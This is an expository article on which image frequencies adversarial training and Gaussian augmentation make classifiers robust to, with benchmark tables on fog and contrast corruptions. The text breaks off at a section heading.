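# Which image frequencies adversarial training makes a classifier robust to

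## Image frequencies, adversarial training and robust features

An image classifier is a program, today almost always a neural network, that assigns a label such as "frog" or "truck" to a picture. Pixel changes too faint for a person to notice can make an ordinary classifier give the wrong label. Engineers guard against this with adversarial training, which trains the network on pictures altered in this way, but the resulting classifier often does worse than an ordinary one on pictures with simulated fog or reduced contrast.

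*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) reported this effect, both in adversarially trained classifiers and in classifiers trained on images with random noise. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) then proposed an explanation based on spatial frequency, which is how quickly brightness varies across an image. On this account, both kinds of training make a classifier depend less on fine detail and more on broad shading, which fog and loss of contrast disturb.

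### An image as a sum of waves

A greyscale picture is a grid of brightness values, for example from 0 for black to 1 for white. The two-dimensional Fourier transform rewrites this grid as a weighted sum of wave patterns. Each pattern is a set of parallel light and dark stripes with a fixed direction and a fixed number of cycles across the picture. Brayer's *Introduction to Fourier Transforms for Image Processing* explains that the transform gives each pattern a magnitude, which is how much of it the picture contains, and a phase, which is where its stripes fall. Patterns with few cycles are called low frequencies, and those with many cycles are called high frequencies. The pattern with no cycles is a uniform grey, and its weight gives the picture's average brightness.

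If every pixel in a 4 by 4 patch has the value 0.5, only the uniform pattern has any weight in the patch's Fourier transform. If the four columns instead have the values 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 from left to right, the average is still 0.5. The wave with one cycle across the patch accounts for 80% of the variation around that average (the sum of the squared deviations), and the wave with two cycles, the fastest that four pixels can carry, accounts for the other 20%. This smooth ramp has a fast component only because the transform treats the patch as one tile in an endlessly repeating array, which puts the 0.8 at the right edge next to the 0.2 of the following tile. A checkerboard of 0.4 and 0.6 also averages 0.5, but all of its variation is at two cycles in both directions, the highest frequency available.

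*Notes on Fourier Analysis* (Fleet and Jepson, 2005) describes the Fourier transform as an orthonormal change of basis, which amounts to rotating and reflecting the coordinates. This preserves lengths, so the energy of an image (the sum of its squared pixel values) equals the sum of the squared magnitudes of its waves, with suitable scaling. Each frequency therefore has a definite share of the energy, and this division is the image's spectrum. A low-pass filter keeps only the waves below some cut-off, and a high-pass filter keeps only those above it. In Brayer's example, a low-pass filtered portrait is blurry but keeps most of its contrast, while the high-pass version looks entirely black until one stretches the grey values.

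Experiments on robustness often use three collections of labelled photographs. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour images in ten classes, each 32 by 32 pixels. TinyImageNet has 200 classes of images at 64 by 64 pixels. ImageNet, in its most common version, has 1,000 classes and more than a million training photographs, which networks usually receive at 224 by 224 pixels. Since a wave needs at least two pixels per cycle, the highest frequency along a row is 16 cycles on CIFAR-10, 32 on TinyImageNet and 112 on ImageNet. A pattern with 14 cycles across the image is therefore fine detail on CIFAR-10 but fairly coarse structure on ImageNet.

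Natural photographs hold most of their energy at low frequencies. Their average contrast falls roughly in inverse proportion to frequency (an exponent of 1). *Visual adaptation and the amplitude spectra of radiological images* credits this finding to Field (1987), in *Relations between the statistics of natural images and the response properties*, among others. The exponent varies between scenes, and *Nature in motion* gives a range of 0.8 to 1.6, with an average of about 1.2. Energy is proportional to the square of contrast, so with an exponent of 1, a wave of ten cycles carries a hundredth of the energy of a wave of one cycle. There are more distinct waves at high frequencies, which offsets part of the drop, but with the same exponent only a little over a fifth of the variation in a picture the size of a CIFAR-10 image lies between 8 and 16 cycles.

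Independent noise has a quite different spectrum from a photograph. Suppose every pixel receives an independent Gaussian value with the same spread. Describing the image by waves instead of pixels is a rotation of the coordinates, which leaves the noise independent and equally strong in each coordinate, so every wave has the same expected energy. About three quarters of the waves with up to 16 cycles have more than 8, so they carry about three quarters of the noise energy in that range. Yin and colleagues use "high" and "low" relative to the spectrum of a photograph. Pixel noise has energy at every frequency, but it counts as a high-frequency corruption because a larger share of its energy is at high frequencies than in a photograph.

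### Training against small changes

Adversarial training starts from a decision about which changes a classifier has to withstand. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, express the method as a min-max problem. Let $x$ be an image, $y$ its correct label, $\theta$ the adjustable weights of the network and $L$ the loss, a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse. With $\Delta$ for the set of permitted changes, training looks for

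$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta\in\Delta} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\right].$$

The inner maximum is the permitted change to one image that increases the loss most. The outer minimum is the set of weights that gives the lowest average loss on those worst cases. The usual choice of $\Delta$ is an ℓ∞ budget ε, which lets each pixel value change by at most ε, independently of the others. A common value for CIFAR-10 is 8/255, or eight steps on the 256-level brightness scale used in image files. The budget does not depend on frequency. A checkerboard of amplitude ε and a uniform brightening by ε both fall within it, and they have the same energy.

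No formula gives the inner maximum for a neural network, so Mądry and colleagues approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD starts at a random point within the budget and computes how the loss responds to each pixel. It then moves every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the loss, and returns any pixel that has changed by more than ε to the limit. After several rounds, the network trains on the altered image with its original label. Mądry and colleagues ran the search from 100,000 random starting points for each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, without outliers. This is good evidence that PGD comes close to the worst case that gradient methods can find, though they concede that isolated points with a much higher loss could exist. A small adversarial loss indicates robustness only to the changes in $\Delta$, so a network that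 achieves one for ε = 8/255 may still fail when fog changes thousands of pixels by much more than that.

For Gaussian augmentation, Yin and colleagues add independent Gaussian noise to every pixel at each training step, without searching for a perturbation. They draw the noise's standard deviation uniformly between 0 and a maximum σ, which is 0.1 for CIFAR-10 and 0.4 for ImageNet, and clip the resulting pixel values to the range from 0 to 1.

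Random noise and a worst-case change may seem to have little in common, but Ford and colleagues show that for a linear classifier they measure the same distance. Suppose the classifier mislabels a share μ of the noisy copies of some picture, where the noise has standard deviation σ. The nearest mislabelled point then lies at the distance

$$d = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With an error rate of 1% and σ = 0.1, this gives about 0.23. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values (32 × 32 pixels in three colours), so a typical noisy copy lies about 5.54 away from the original. The nearest error is more than twenty times closer than the noise that revealed it. Real networks are not linear, but those that Ford and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet mostly stayed near the linear prediction. On CIFAR-10 both kinds of training improved tolerance of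 noise and increased the distance to the nearest error, Gaussian augmentation doing more for the former and adversarial training more for the latter. One adversarially trained network for handwritten digits was an exception, since it withstood small perturbations better without any gain in noise. The kinship between the two methods is therefore a regularity of photographic classifiers and no theorem about networks in general.

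### Features that are robust to some changes and not to others

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, supply the definition of robustness that makes the trade-off with fog easy to state. They treat a two-class problem with labels +1 and −1. A feature is any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean zero and variance one over the data. It is ρ-useful, for some ρ > 0, if it correlates with the label:

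$$\mathbb{E}\left[y\cdot f(x)\right] \ge \rho.$$

It is γ-robustly useful, for some γ > 0, if a correlation of at least γ remains after the worst change in a specified set:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} y\cdot f(x+\delta)\right] \ge \gamma.$$

A useful feature is non-robust if it fails this condition for every γ ≥ 0. Such a feature helps the classifier on unaltered images, but someone who can alter the image can use it to make the classifier err.

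Whether a feature is robust depends on the set $\Delta$, which is part of the definition. For example, grey patches might fall into two equally common classes. Patches labelled +1 have an average brightness 0.1 above mid-grey and a faint checkerboard of amplitude 0.02. Patches labelled −1 have an average brightness 0.1 below mid-grey and the same checkerboard with light and dark swapped. Average brightness and the checkerboard are two features, each scaled to equal the label on every unaltered patch. The table gives $y\cdot f$ before any change and after the worst change in each of two sets.

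| Feature | No change | Each pixel may move by 8/255 | The whole patch may brighten or darken by 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkerboard | 1 | −0.57 | 1 |
| Average brightness | 1 | 0.69 | −2 |

The pixel budget, about 0.031, is enough to cancel a checkerboard of 0.02 and replace it with its opposite, but it removes less than a third of a brightness difference of 0.1. A uniform shift of 0.3 leaves the checkerboard intact but overwhelms the brightness difference. Each feature is therefore robustly useful under one set of changes and non-robust under the other. Adversarial training with the pixel budget would favour brightness, and the resulting classifier would do worse on a hazy day than one that relied on the checkerboard. As in these patches, the strong signals in photographs tend to lie at low frequencies.

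Ilyas and colleagues also tested whether real datasets contain useful, non-robust features. They modified the CIFAR-10 training images so that, as far as possible, only the features of an adversarially trained network still predicted the label. A network trained normally on these images had good accuracy on the original test set and kept a fair part of that accuracy under adversarial attack. For the converse test, they altered each original training image slightly until a standard network assigned it to another class, then labeled it as that class. Nearly every label in the new set looks wrong to a person, but a network trained on it did well on ordinary test images, so the small alterations must have contained patterns that do correlate with the classes.

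These experiments do not involve frequency, and the framework has known gaps. Ilyas and colleagues accept that some adversarial examples exploit no predictive pattern. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs" and attributes them to blind spots in a particular set of weights. Ilyas and colleagues also define features very broadly, so that any function can be one. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) instead defines a feature as a filter that turns one image into another, and counts it as truly useful only if it works across several learning methods. This definition suits frequency bands well, because a low-pass filter is a feature of this kind.

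### Sensitivity and reliance

A model's "frequency bias" can mean either its sensitivity or its reliance. Sensitivity is how much the model's output or error changes when a given frequency is perturbed, while reliance is how much its accuracy depends on the information at that frequency. Yin and colleagues measure sensitivity by adding a single wave of fixed strength to the test images and recording the error rate, then repeating this at other frequencies. Measuring reliance requires removing information. *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (2023) lists earlier work of both kinds, including a study by Abello and colleagues that removed individual frequency components with filters and measured the effect on accuracy.

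A classifier can rely on a frequency without being sensitive to small changes in it, and the reverse is also possible. A classifier that uses only the average brightness of the grey patches relies entirely on the lowest frequency, yet a brightness change of 0.03 alters none of its decisions, because the signal is three times as large. A network may also have large weights on a frequency that carries no information about the classes. Filtering out that frequency does not reduce accuracy, but adding a wave at it can ruin the output.

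Interpreting filtering experiments also requires knowing what the network saw in training. Yin and colleagues trained and tested ImageNet classifiers on severely filtered pictures. Accuracy stayed above 30% on low-pass filtered pictures that looked like blobs of colour, and above 50% on high-pass filtered pictures that a person can hardly see. Both low and high frequencies therefore contain information a classifier can use. These results don't show how much of it an ordinary classifier uses, because these networks were trained on the filtered pictures and had no other information to use.

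Another method is to run an attack and compute the spectrum of the perturbations it produces. In *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026) interpret a larger share of perturbation energy in a band as greater reliance on that band. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) uses "reliance" in the same way. The method measures something closer to sensitivity, because an attack with a limited budget concentrates on the frequencies where a small change does the most damage, whether or not the model's accuracy depends on the information there. Yin and colleagues also warn that these spectra depend on how the attack constructs its perturbations. Shao and colleagues checked for this by repeating their analysis with other budgets, a different measure of perturbation size and a simpler one-step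 attack, and the profiles hardly changed.

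## Fog and contrast results on CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C

Most of the evidence on fog and contrast comes from two public benchmarks, CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced them in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. They applied simulated corruptions to the CIFAR-10 test images and the ImageNet validation images and kept the original labels. Each corruption follows a fixed procedure that does not search for a classifier's weaknesses.

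### The corruptions and the error score

The main set has fifteen corruptions in four groups. The noise group contains Gaussian noise, shot noise (the grain of a photograph taken in poor light) and impulse noise (scattered pixels with extreme values). The blur group contains defocus, frosted-glass, motion and zoom blur. The weather group contains snow, frost, fog and brightness, and the digital group contains contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression. Each corruption has five severity levels, so a full test runs the classifier on 75 corrupted copies of the image set.

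There are also four extra corruptions, including speckle noise and Gaussian blur. On CIFAR-10, Ford and colleagues and Yin and colleagues both used these two in place of Gaussian noise and frost, so they did not test models trained with Gaussian noise on that same noise. This is only a partial safeguard, because training with Gaussian noise can also affect results on the other kinds of noise, as Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021) point out in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*.

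Some papers report the plain average of accuracy over all corruptions and levels. Others report the mean corruption error (mCE), which compares a classifier's errors with those of a baseline. Let $E_{c,s}(f)$ be the error rate of classifier $f$ on corruption $c$ at severity $s$, and let $f_0$ be the baseline. With $K$ corruptions,

$$\mathrm{mCE}(f) = \frac{100}{K}\sum_{c=1}^{K}\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{c,s}(f)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{c,s}(f_0)}.$$

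A score of 100 equals the baseline, and lower is better. The usual baseline on ImageNet-C is AlexNet, a deep network from 2012. CIFAR-10 has no standard AlexNet, so Yin and colleagues use their own "natural" classifier, one with ordinary training, as the baseline.

### Accuracy by corruption and severity

Ford and colleagues compared three CIFAR-10 networks with the same Wide ResNet architecture. They used the naturally trained and adversarially trained (ε = 8/255) networks released by Mądry and colleagues, and trained the third themselves with Gaussian augmentation up to σ = 0.1. Average accuracy over the fifteen corruptions rose from 76.3% for the natural network to 80.9% with adversarial training and 81.2% with Gaussian augmentation. On fog and contrast, however, both methods reduced accuracy, and the reduction grew with severity. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

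| Corruption and training | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog, natural | 94.9 | 94.8 | 94.0 | 91.7 | 76.6 |
| Fog, adversarial | 86.8 | 84.7 | 79.2 | 68.4 | 44.2 |
| Fog, Gaussian | 91.5 | 86.1 | 77.9 | 64.1 | 38.0 |
| Contrast, natural | 94.7 | 94.2 | 93.7 | 92.5 | 85.7 |
| Contrast, adversarial | 86.7 | 84.6 | 82.1 | 76.4 | 55.3 |
| Contrast, Gaussian | 90.5 | 77.1 | 63.7 | 43.7 | 19.4 |

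On the most severe contrast corruption, accuracy was 85.66% for the naturally trained network, 55.29% for the adversarially trained one, and 19.4% for the one trained with Gaussian augmentation. Random guessing would get 10%. When Ford and colleagues raised the maximum σ of the training noise from 0.1 to 0.4, average accuracy fell from 71.5% to 51.8% on fog and from 58.9% to 41.5% on contrast.

Yin and colleagues repeated the comparison on CIFAR-10-C and added a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, for which they tested Gaussian augmentation but not adversarial training. The accuracies are percentages averaged over the five severities. The average row covers fifteen corruptions for CIFAR-10 and the twelve they could generate for ImageNet.

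| Test images | CIFAR-10, natural | CIFAR-10, Gaussian | CIFAR-10, adversarial | ImageNet, natural | ImageNet, Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96.3 | 93.7 | 87.3 | 76.2 | 74.3 |
| Shot noise | 67.7 | 92.3 | 82.8 | 42.9 | 68.2 |
| Impulse noise | 54.3 | 83.1 | 68.8 | 42.1 | 67.9 |
| Glass blur | 56.8 | 80.5 | 80.2 | 41.9 | 52.2 |
| Defocus blur | 84.6 | 83.7 | 83.6 | 50.2 | 52.9 |
| Pixelation | 73.2 | 89.8 | 85.3 | 58.3 | 61.7 |
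| JPEG compression | 80.1 | 90.8 | 85.4 | 66.3 | 70.0 |
| Brightness | 94.9 | 92.4 | 87.1 | 69.8 | 66.9 |
| Fog | 90.0 | 71.9 | 72.6 | 57.2 | 47.4 |
| Contrast | 82.3 | 57.0 | 77.0 | 44.5 | 35.8 |
| Average | 77.3 | 82.9 | 81.0 | 50.9 | 57.4 |
| mCE | 100 | 98 | 108 | – | – |

The figures for the adversarially trained network match Ford and colleagues' to within a tenth of a point on all fifteen corruptions, so the two papers almost certainly tested the same network. Noise and glass blur show the largest gains on both datasets. Performance on defocus blur hardly changes on CIFAR-10, so these methods do not help with every kind of blur.

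The adversarially trained network has a better average accuracy than the natural one but a worse mCE, because mCE is an average of ratios and the same increase in error raises it more where the baseline makes few errors. The natural network misclassifies 5.1% of brightened images and the adversarially trained one about 13%, a ratio of 2.6. For fog the ratio is 2.7. Without these two corruptions, the mCE of the adversarially trained network would be 84 instead of 108. Whether adversarial training "improves" or "reduces" corruption robustness on CIFAR-10-C may therefore depend only on the choice of average.

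The ImageNet results also depend on file format. Hendrycks and Dietterich distribute ImageNet-C as JPEG files, and the compression slightly degrades the images. Ford and colleagues tested an Inception v3 network both on these files and on images that they had corrupted in memory, without compression. In memory, Gaussian augmentation lowered average accuracy from 59.9% to 54.0% on fog and from 45.2% to 39.0% on contrast. On the JPEG files the drop almost disappeared, with accuracy going from 52.4% to 52.3% on fog and from 35.9% to 35.8% on contrast. Compression lowered the ordinary network's accuracy on fog by 7.5 points, but the noise-trained network's by only 1.7. Presumably the noise-trained network is more robust to compression artefacts, which offsets its lower accuracy on fog.

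### Brittleness and lost clean accuracy

Adversarial training also lowers a classifier's accuracy on clean images, so its accuracy in fog reflects both this general loss and any specific weakness to fog. Subtracting each network's accuracy in fog from its own clean accuracy separates the two. By this measure, both adversarial training and Gaussian augmentation make a classifier more brittle to fog. In Yin and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results, accuracy falls by 6.3 percentage points in fog for the naturally trained network, 14.6 for the adversarially trained one and 21.8 for the one trained with Gaussian augmentation.

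The contrast corruption lowers accuracy by 14.0 points for the natural network and 36.7 for the one with Gaussian augmentation, but only 10.3 for the adversarially trained network. By these figures, adversarial training does not make the network more brittle to contrast on average. Its accuracy under the corruption is lower than the natural network's (77.0% versus 82.3%) entirely because its clean accuracy is lower.

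That conclusion depends heavily on which natural network is used for comparison. Ford and colleagues' natural network averages 92.2% on contrast, ten points more than Yin and colleagues' network of the same architecture, although both score about 95% or 96% on clean images. It loses only about 3 points to contrast, so the adversarially trained network's loss of 10.3 points is clearly greater brittleness by comparison. Ford and colleagues' natural network is probably the closer match to their adversarially trained one, since both came from the same release. Only Ford and colleagues give figures for the highest severity, at which their adversarially trained network is 32 points below its clean accuracy and their natural one is about 9 points below.

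Kireev and colleagues trained their own standard and adversarially trained versions of a smaller network, ResNet-18, and found the same pattern. They used an ℓ2 budget, which limits the Euclidean length of the whole change instead of the change to each pixel. Their standard network lost 18.7 points on contrast and 6.6 on fog, while the best adversarially trained one lost 30.1 and 16.1. On balance, adversarial training does seem to make CIFAR-10 classifiers more brittle to both contrast and fog, but Yin and colleagues' averages are not good evidence for the effect on contrast.

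Measuring robustness by the loss from clean accuracy can make a poor classifier look robust, because it has less accuracy to lose. Hendrycks and Dietterich's relative mCE measures losses this way, and Kireev and colleagues warn that a classifier that gives the same answer to every image gets a perfect relative mCE of 0. This problem is small for networks with clean accuracies of 87% and 96%, and comparing the share of clean accuracy that each keeps leads to the same conclusion. On Yin and colleagues' figures, the adversarially trained network keeps 83% of its clean accuracy in fog and the natural one keeps 93%. Under reduced contrast, the adversarially trained network keeps 88% and the natural one 85%.

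### The spectrum of a corruption

To explain this pattern, Yin and colleagues measure which frequencies each corruption changes. They take the Fourier transform of the difference $C(X)-X$ between the corrupted image $C(X)$ and the original $X$, then average the magnitudes over the CIFAR-10 validation images. Blur removes fine detail, so the difference it produces consists largely of that detail. Fog and contrast produce differences with most of their energy at low frequencies.

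For contrast one can work out the reason exactly. Reducing contrast moves every pixel towards the image's average $m$ by the same proportion. If a share $k$ of the original contrast remains, then

$$C(X) = m + k\,(X-m), \qquad C(X)-X = -(1-k)\,(X-m).$$

Lowering a photograph's contrast adds a fainter, inverted copy of the photograph without its average, and this copy has the photograph's spectrum. In Kireev and colleagues' measurements on CIFAR-10-C, the average size of this change grows from 2.80 at the first severity level to 9.51 at the fifth. The five values are almost exactly what contrast losses of 25%, 50%, 60%, 70% and 85% would produce.

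Yin and colleagues then reduce each spectrum to one number, the fraction of the corruption's energy at high frequencies:

$$\frac{\lVert H(C(X)-X)\rVert^2}{\lVert C(X)-X\rVert^2}.$$

Here $H$ is a high-pass filter, and the double bars denote Euclidean length. The fraction is averaged over all validation images and all five severities. On a 32 by 32 image, the filter keeps a square of 27 by 27 waves around the highest frequency, which are all the waves with at least three cycles both across and down the picture. Independent pixel noise has the same expected energy in every wave, so its fraction is about 729/1,024, or 0.71. A contrast change gives roughly 0.27 if wave strength is inversely proportional to frequency. "High" here includes fairly coarse structure. Because the filter is square, fine vertical stripes that do not vary from top to bottom count as low-frequency, since they have no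 vertical cycles.

Finally, Yin and colleagues plot the change in accuracy relative to the natural network against the high-frequency fraction of each corruption. The fitted lines rise for both Gaussian augmentation and adversarial training. Both methods tend to improve accuracy on corruptions with a lot of high-frequency energy and reduce it on those with little. A network with a low-pass filter in front of it shows the same tendency.

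A line fitted through fifteen corruptions is modest evidence, and the vertical axis again includes the loss of clean accuracy. The adversarially trained network is 9.0 points behind the natural one on clean images. Fog is the only corruption on which it is further behind, at 17.3 points. The clean loss lowers every plotted point equally, so it does not affect the slope, and the line still supports the claim that adversarial training helps more against high-frequency corruptions. In these averages, only fog supports the stronger claim that adversarial training creates a special weakness at low frequencies. The evidence for such a weakness is better for the network trained with Gaussian augmentation, which is 2.6 points behind the natural one on clean images but 18.0 behind on fog and 25.2 behind on contrast.

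Frequency does not fully explain how much damage a corruption does, as a comparison of brightness and fog shows. Brightening raises all the pixels together, so most of its energy should lie at or near the lowest frequency. It is also a larger change than fog, with an average size at the highest severity of 12.95 in Kireev and colleagues' measurements, against 10.20 for fog. Yet brightness lowers the accuracy of the adversarially trained network in Yin and colleagues' table by only 0.2 points from its clean accuracy, while fog, which is also low-frequency, does much more damage. A possible reason is that photographs of any class vary in overall exposure, so a classifier learns to ignore a uniform shift even if it uses broad shading. Fog adds an uneven haze, which creates false shading within the picture and washes out the original.

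Most of the energy that the contrast corruption removes is at low frequencies, but it weakens every frequency by the same proportion, so fine detail fades as much as broad shading. Adversarial training might reduce accuracy on low-contrast images for a reason unrelated to frequency. Training with a budget of 8/255 discourages the network from using patterns as faint as the checkerboard in the grey patches. A pattern of amplitude 0.1 is strong enough to use, but the fifth contrast level reduces its amplitude to 0.015. A network that had learned to ignore such faint patterns would do reasonably well at mild severities and then fail abruptly, much as the adversarially trained network does in Ford and colleagues' figures. The benchmark results are consistent with both this explanation and a preference for low frequencies, so telling them apart requires perturbing one frequency at a time.

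### Whether the budget explains the conflicting results

Adversarial training looks much worse on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10. Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, tested networks that other groups had trained against ℓ∞ perturbations. An adversarially trained ResNet-50 averaged 29.1% accuracy on ImageNet-C, against 39.2% for an ordinary one. For the larger ResNet-152 the figures were 35.0% and 45.0%, although the adversarially trained version also had an additional denoising layer. Much of the drop came from fog and contrast. Accuracy in fog fell from 45.8% to 5.8% on the ResNet-50 and from 49.1% to 4.6% on the ResNet-152. Under reduced contrast, it fell from 39.1% to 7.8% on the ResNet-50 and from 42.8% to 9.3% on the ResNet-152.

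The adversarially trained ResNet-50 still classified 60.5% of clean images and 51.1% of brightened ones correctly, so lower clean accuracy cannot explain such figures. Compression cannot explain them either, because Rusak and colleagues used the JPEG files, which had hidden the smaller accuracy loss from Gaussian augmentation in Ford and colleagues' test. The ResNet-50's accuracy improved on some high-frequency corruptions, rising from 44.8% to 53.4% on pixelation. On Gaussian noise, however, it fell from 29.3% to 20.5%, while the ResNet-152's stayed at about 35%. The gain in noise tolerance on CIFAR-10 thus did not carry over to these two ImageNet networks.

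Kireev and colleagues objected that earlier studies had used existing robust networks without adjusting the perturbation budget. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with a range of ℓ∞ budgets. Standard training gave 74.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, the customary ε = 8/255 gave 73.8%, and ε = 1/255 gave 82.7%. The smallest of these budgets reduced clean accuracy only from 95.1% to 93.3%. They argue that a larger ε reduces clean accuracy more, which in turn lowers accuracy on corrupted images. Ford and colleagues did find a gain at 8/255, but with a different architecture and training settings.

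The size of the budget can therefore determine whether adversarial training raises or lowers average accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, but it does not determine the effect on fog and contrast. Kireev and colleagues also trained networks with nine ℓ2 radii, including 0 (standard training), and reported the accuracy on every corruption. The table shows accuracy in per cent for seven of these radii.

| Corruption | 0 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 |
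|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 47.1 | 59.6 | 76.0 | 83.4 | 85.1 | 83.8 | 78.4 |
| Brightness | 93.3 | 93.2 | 93.0 | 92.0 | 90.2 | 85.4 | 79.0 |
| Fog | 88.5 | 86.7 | 80.8 | 77.5 | 71.5 | 61.5 | 54.1 |
| Contrast | 76.4 | 72.3 | 65.9 | 63.5 | 59.3 | 50.5 | 44.0 |
| Average of fifteen | 74.6 | 78.2 | 81.9 | 83.4 | 82.9 | 79.4 | 73.7 |

Accuracy on most corruptions peaks at an intermediate training radius, and average accuracy peaks at 0.1. Accuracy on fog and contrast falls with every increase in radius. Training at a radius of just 0.01 lowers it by 1.8 points on fog and 4.1 on contrast, though a change of that length, spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, moves each value by only about a twentieth of one brightness step. Raising the radius from 0 to 0.1 lowers accuracy by 11.0 points on fog and 12.9 on contrast, but by only 1.3 on brightness, about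 the same as on clean images. No radius in this range keeps the gain on noise without lowering accuracy on fog and contrast.

The same figures contradict the paper's claim that ℓ2 adversarial training helps in all four groups of corruptions. At the best radius, accuracy on snow, frost, fog and brightness averages 85.8%, against 86.3% for standard training, because the loss on fog is larger than the gain on frost.

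Even with the best budget, adversarial training barely raised average accuracy on corrupted images from ImageNet-100, a subset with every tenth ImageNet class. Accuracy was 47.5% with standard training, 47.7% with the best ℓ∞ budget and 48.4% with the best ℓ2 budget. A smaller ε might have prevented the overall loss that Rusak and colleagues observed, but these results give no reason to expect a gain as large as on CIFAR-10. It is unclear whether a smaller ε would have prevented the losses on fog and contrast on ImageNet, because the results for each corruption at different radii cover only ℓ2 training on CIFAR-10.

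Keeping some clean images in training reduces the loss of accuracy on fog and contrast. Rusak and colleagues added Gaussian noise to only half of each training batch. Their best ResNet-50 with a fixed noise level reached 49% accuracy on ImageNet-C, up from 39%, while fog fell from 46% to 44% and contrast stayed at 39%. ImageNet-C's compressed files may explain part of this result. On CIFAR-10-C, which has no added compression, Kireev and colleagues measured 71.5% accuracy on fog and 58.4% on contrast with noise on every training image. With noise on half of the images, accuracy rose to 78.7% and 66.3%, still about ten points below standard training on both.

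Kireev and colleagues attribute the benefit of the half-and-half method to reduced σ-overfitting, in which a network trained only on noise of one strength does best near that strength and worse on cleaner images. Adversarial training with a small budget did not have this problem, and mixing in clean images did not improve its average.

AdvProp, a variant of adversarial training, avoids nearly all of the usual loss of accuracy on fog. It trains on clean and adversarial images together but keeps separate normalisation statistics for each, and uses the clean ones at test time. In Kireev and colleagues' tests, its average accuracy on CIFAR-10-C was 82.9%, nearly as high as with the best ℓ2 training, and its accuracy on fog was 88.2%, practically the same as the 88.5% from standard training. Accuracy on contrast still fell, from 76.4% to 68.6%, and the gain on Gaussian noise was smaller. A training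 method can therefore remove the weakness to fog but leave the weakness to contrast, even though both are low-frequency corruptions by Yin and colleagues' measure.

A single corruption score hides these differences. Rusak and colleagues also tested an AlexNet trained against universal perturbations, which are fixed patterns that fool a classifier on almost any image. Its average accuracy on ImageNet-C rose slightly, from 21.1% to 22.2%, but its accuracy fell from 18.1% to 4.3% on fog and from 14.7% to 4.8% on contrast. Newer papers still present corruption robustness as a general property. For example, *A Study on Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Prototypical Learning* (Zarei Sabzevar, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues, 2025) describes its adversarial training method as competitive under common corruptions, which can be true on average even if the classifier fails in fog.

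## Measuring a model's sensitivity frequency by frequency

Fog and contrast corruptions change many frequencies at once, so benchmark accuracy cannot show which ones cause the errors. Yin and colleagues therefore disturbed images at one frequency at a time and plotted a network's error rates as a Fourier heat map, with one cell for each frequency. They also tested networks on filtered noise and filtered images. Other groups have measured sensitivity with attacks, distances and gradients.

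### The Fourier heat map

For each frequency $(i,j)$, Yin and colleagues build a pattern $U_{i,j}$ that contains only that wave and has a Euclidean length of 1. Its Fourier transform is zero except at $(i,j)$ and at the mirror position on the other side of the centre, because a real-valued wave always occupies both. They then change a test image $X$ to

$$\widetilde{X}_{i,j} = X + r\,v\,U_{i,j},$$

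where $v$ is the norm of the perturbation and $r$ is either +1 or −1, with equal probability. Changing the sign swaps the light and dark stripes. In a colour image they perturb the red, green and blue channels independently, so the stripes are often coloured.

For each frequency $(i,j)$, researchers run the network on perturbed copies of many test images and record the error rate in the corresponding cell. The lowest frequencies are in the middle of the map and the highest are at the edges. Most waves occupy two cells, so a 32 by 32 map contains 514 separate measurements in its 1,024 cells.

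The CIFAR-10 tests used a norm of 4 and 1,000 random test images. In a channel of 1,024 pixels, this norm gives the stripes an amplitude of about 0.18, or 45 of the 256 brightness levels. The ImageNet tests used a norm of 15.7 and the whole validation set. An ImageNet picture has 49 times as many pixels, so the stripes are fainter, at about 25 levels. The main ImageNet maps show only the central 63 by 63 cells, which cover frequencies up to 31 cycles out of a possible 112.

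The naturally trained CIFAR-10 network makes many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. Adversarial training and Gaussian augmentation both greatly reduce the errors at higher frequencies. But these two networks have a smaller area of low error than the naturally trained one in the middle of the map, which shows the lowest frequencies. Yin and colleagues call this weakness "subtle but distinct". Gaussian augmentation has a similar effect on ImageNet, where they did not map an adversarially trained network.

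The cells show the total error rate, not the increase over the error on clean images. The adversarially trained network misclassifies 12.7% of clean CIFAR-10 images and the natural one 3.7%, so part of the difference in the middle of the map is not caused by the added wave. The improvement at high frequencies is large enough that the difference in clean error does not put it in doubt. This improvement is also some evidence against the alternative explanation for the contrast results, that adversarial training teaches a network to ignore faint patterns of any frequency. Stripes of 45 levels are not faint, and a network that had learned only to ignore faint patterns would have no obvious reason to tolerate them at high frequencies in particular.

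Yin and colleagues also drew maps for the networks' intermediate layers, measuring the average distance between a layer's output for the clean image and its output for the perturbed one. These maps can show a disturbance too weak to change the predicted label.

### Band-limited noise

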